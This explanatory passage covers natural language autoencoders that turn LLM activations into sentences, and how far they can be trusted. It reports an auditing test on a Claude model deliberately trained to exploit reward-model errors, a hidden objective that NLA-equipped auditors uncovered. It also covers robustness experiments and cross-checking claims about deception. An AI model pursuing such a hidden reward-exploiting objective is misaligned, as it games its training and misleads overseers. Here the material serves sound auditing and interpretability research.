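A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. This training fails from scratch, so both copies first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about as it reads a text.

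They tested NLAs on a Claude model trained to exploit errors in reward models, as in the auditing game described earlier. AI auditors with an NLA could identify the objective without seeing the model's training data. SAEs trained on generic text didn't reliably help. They had latents for separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier version of the test, the result depended on the SAE's training text. Auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents about reward-model errors and failed with one trained without them.

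An NLA has no dictionary size, but its output still depends on how it is configured. In the same test, NLAs at a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the starting summaries introduce "unknown biases".

The follow-up post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* measured this on Qwen2.5 7B by changing what Claude wrote. When every summary ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, reinforcement learning removed that sentence within 100 steps. When Claude wrote false summaries, 99.3% of the NLA's statements were implausible, but it still explained 68% of the variance in activations, compared with 70% for the normal NLA. Even the normal NLA's share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's NLA for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 64%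 of its claims about a text's theme plausible.

NLAs therefore depend on the choice of layer and starting summaries instead of seed and width. As with SAEs, two NLAs can reconstruct activations almost equally well but produce different descriptions of what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An auditor could similarly train several NLAs from different starting summaries and trust a claim about deception more if it appears in the descriptions from most of them.
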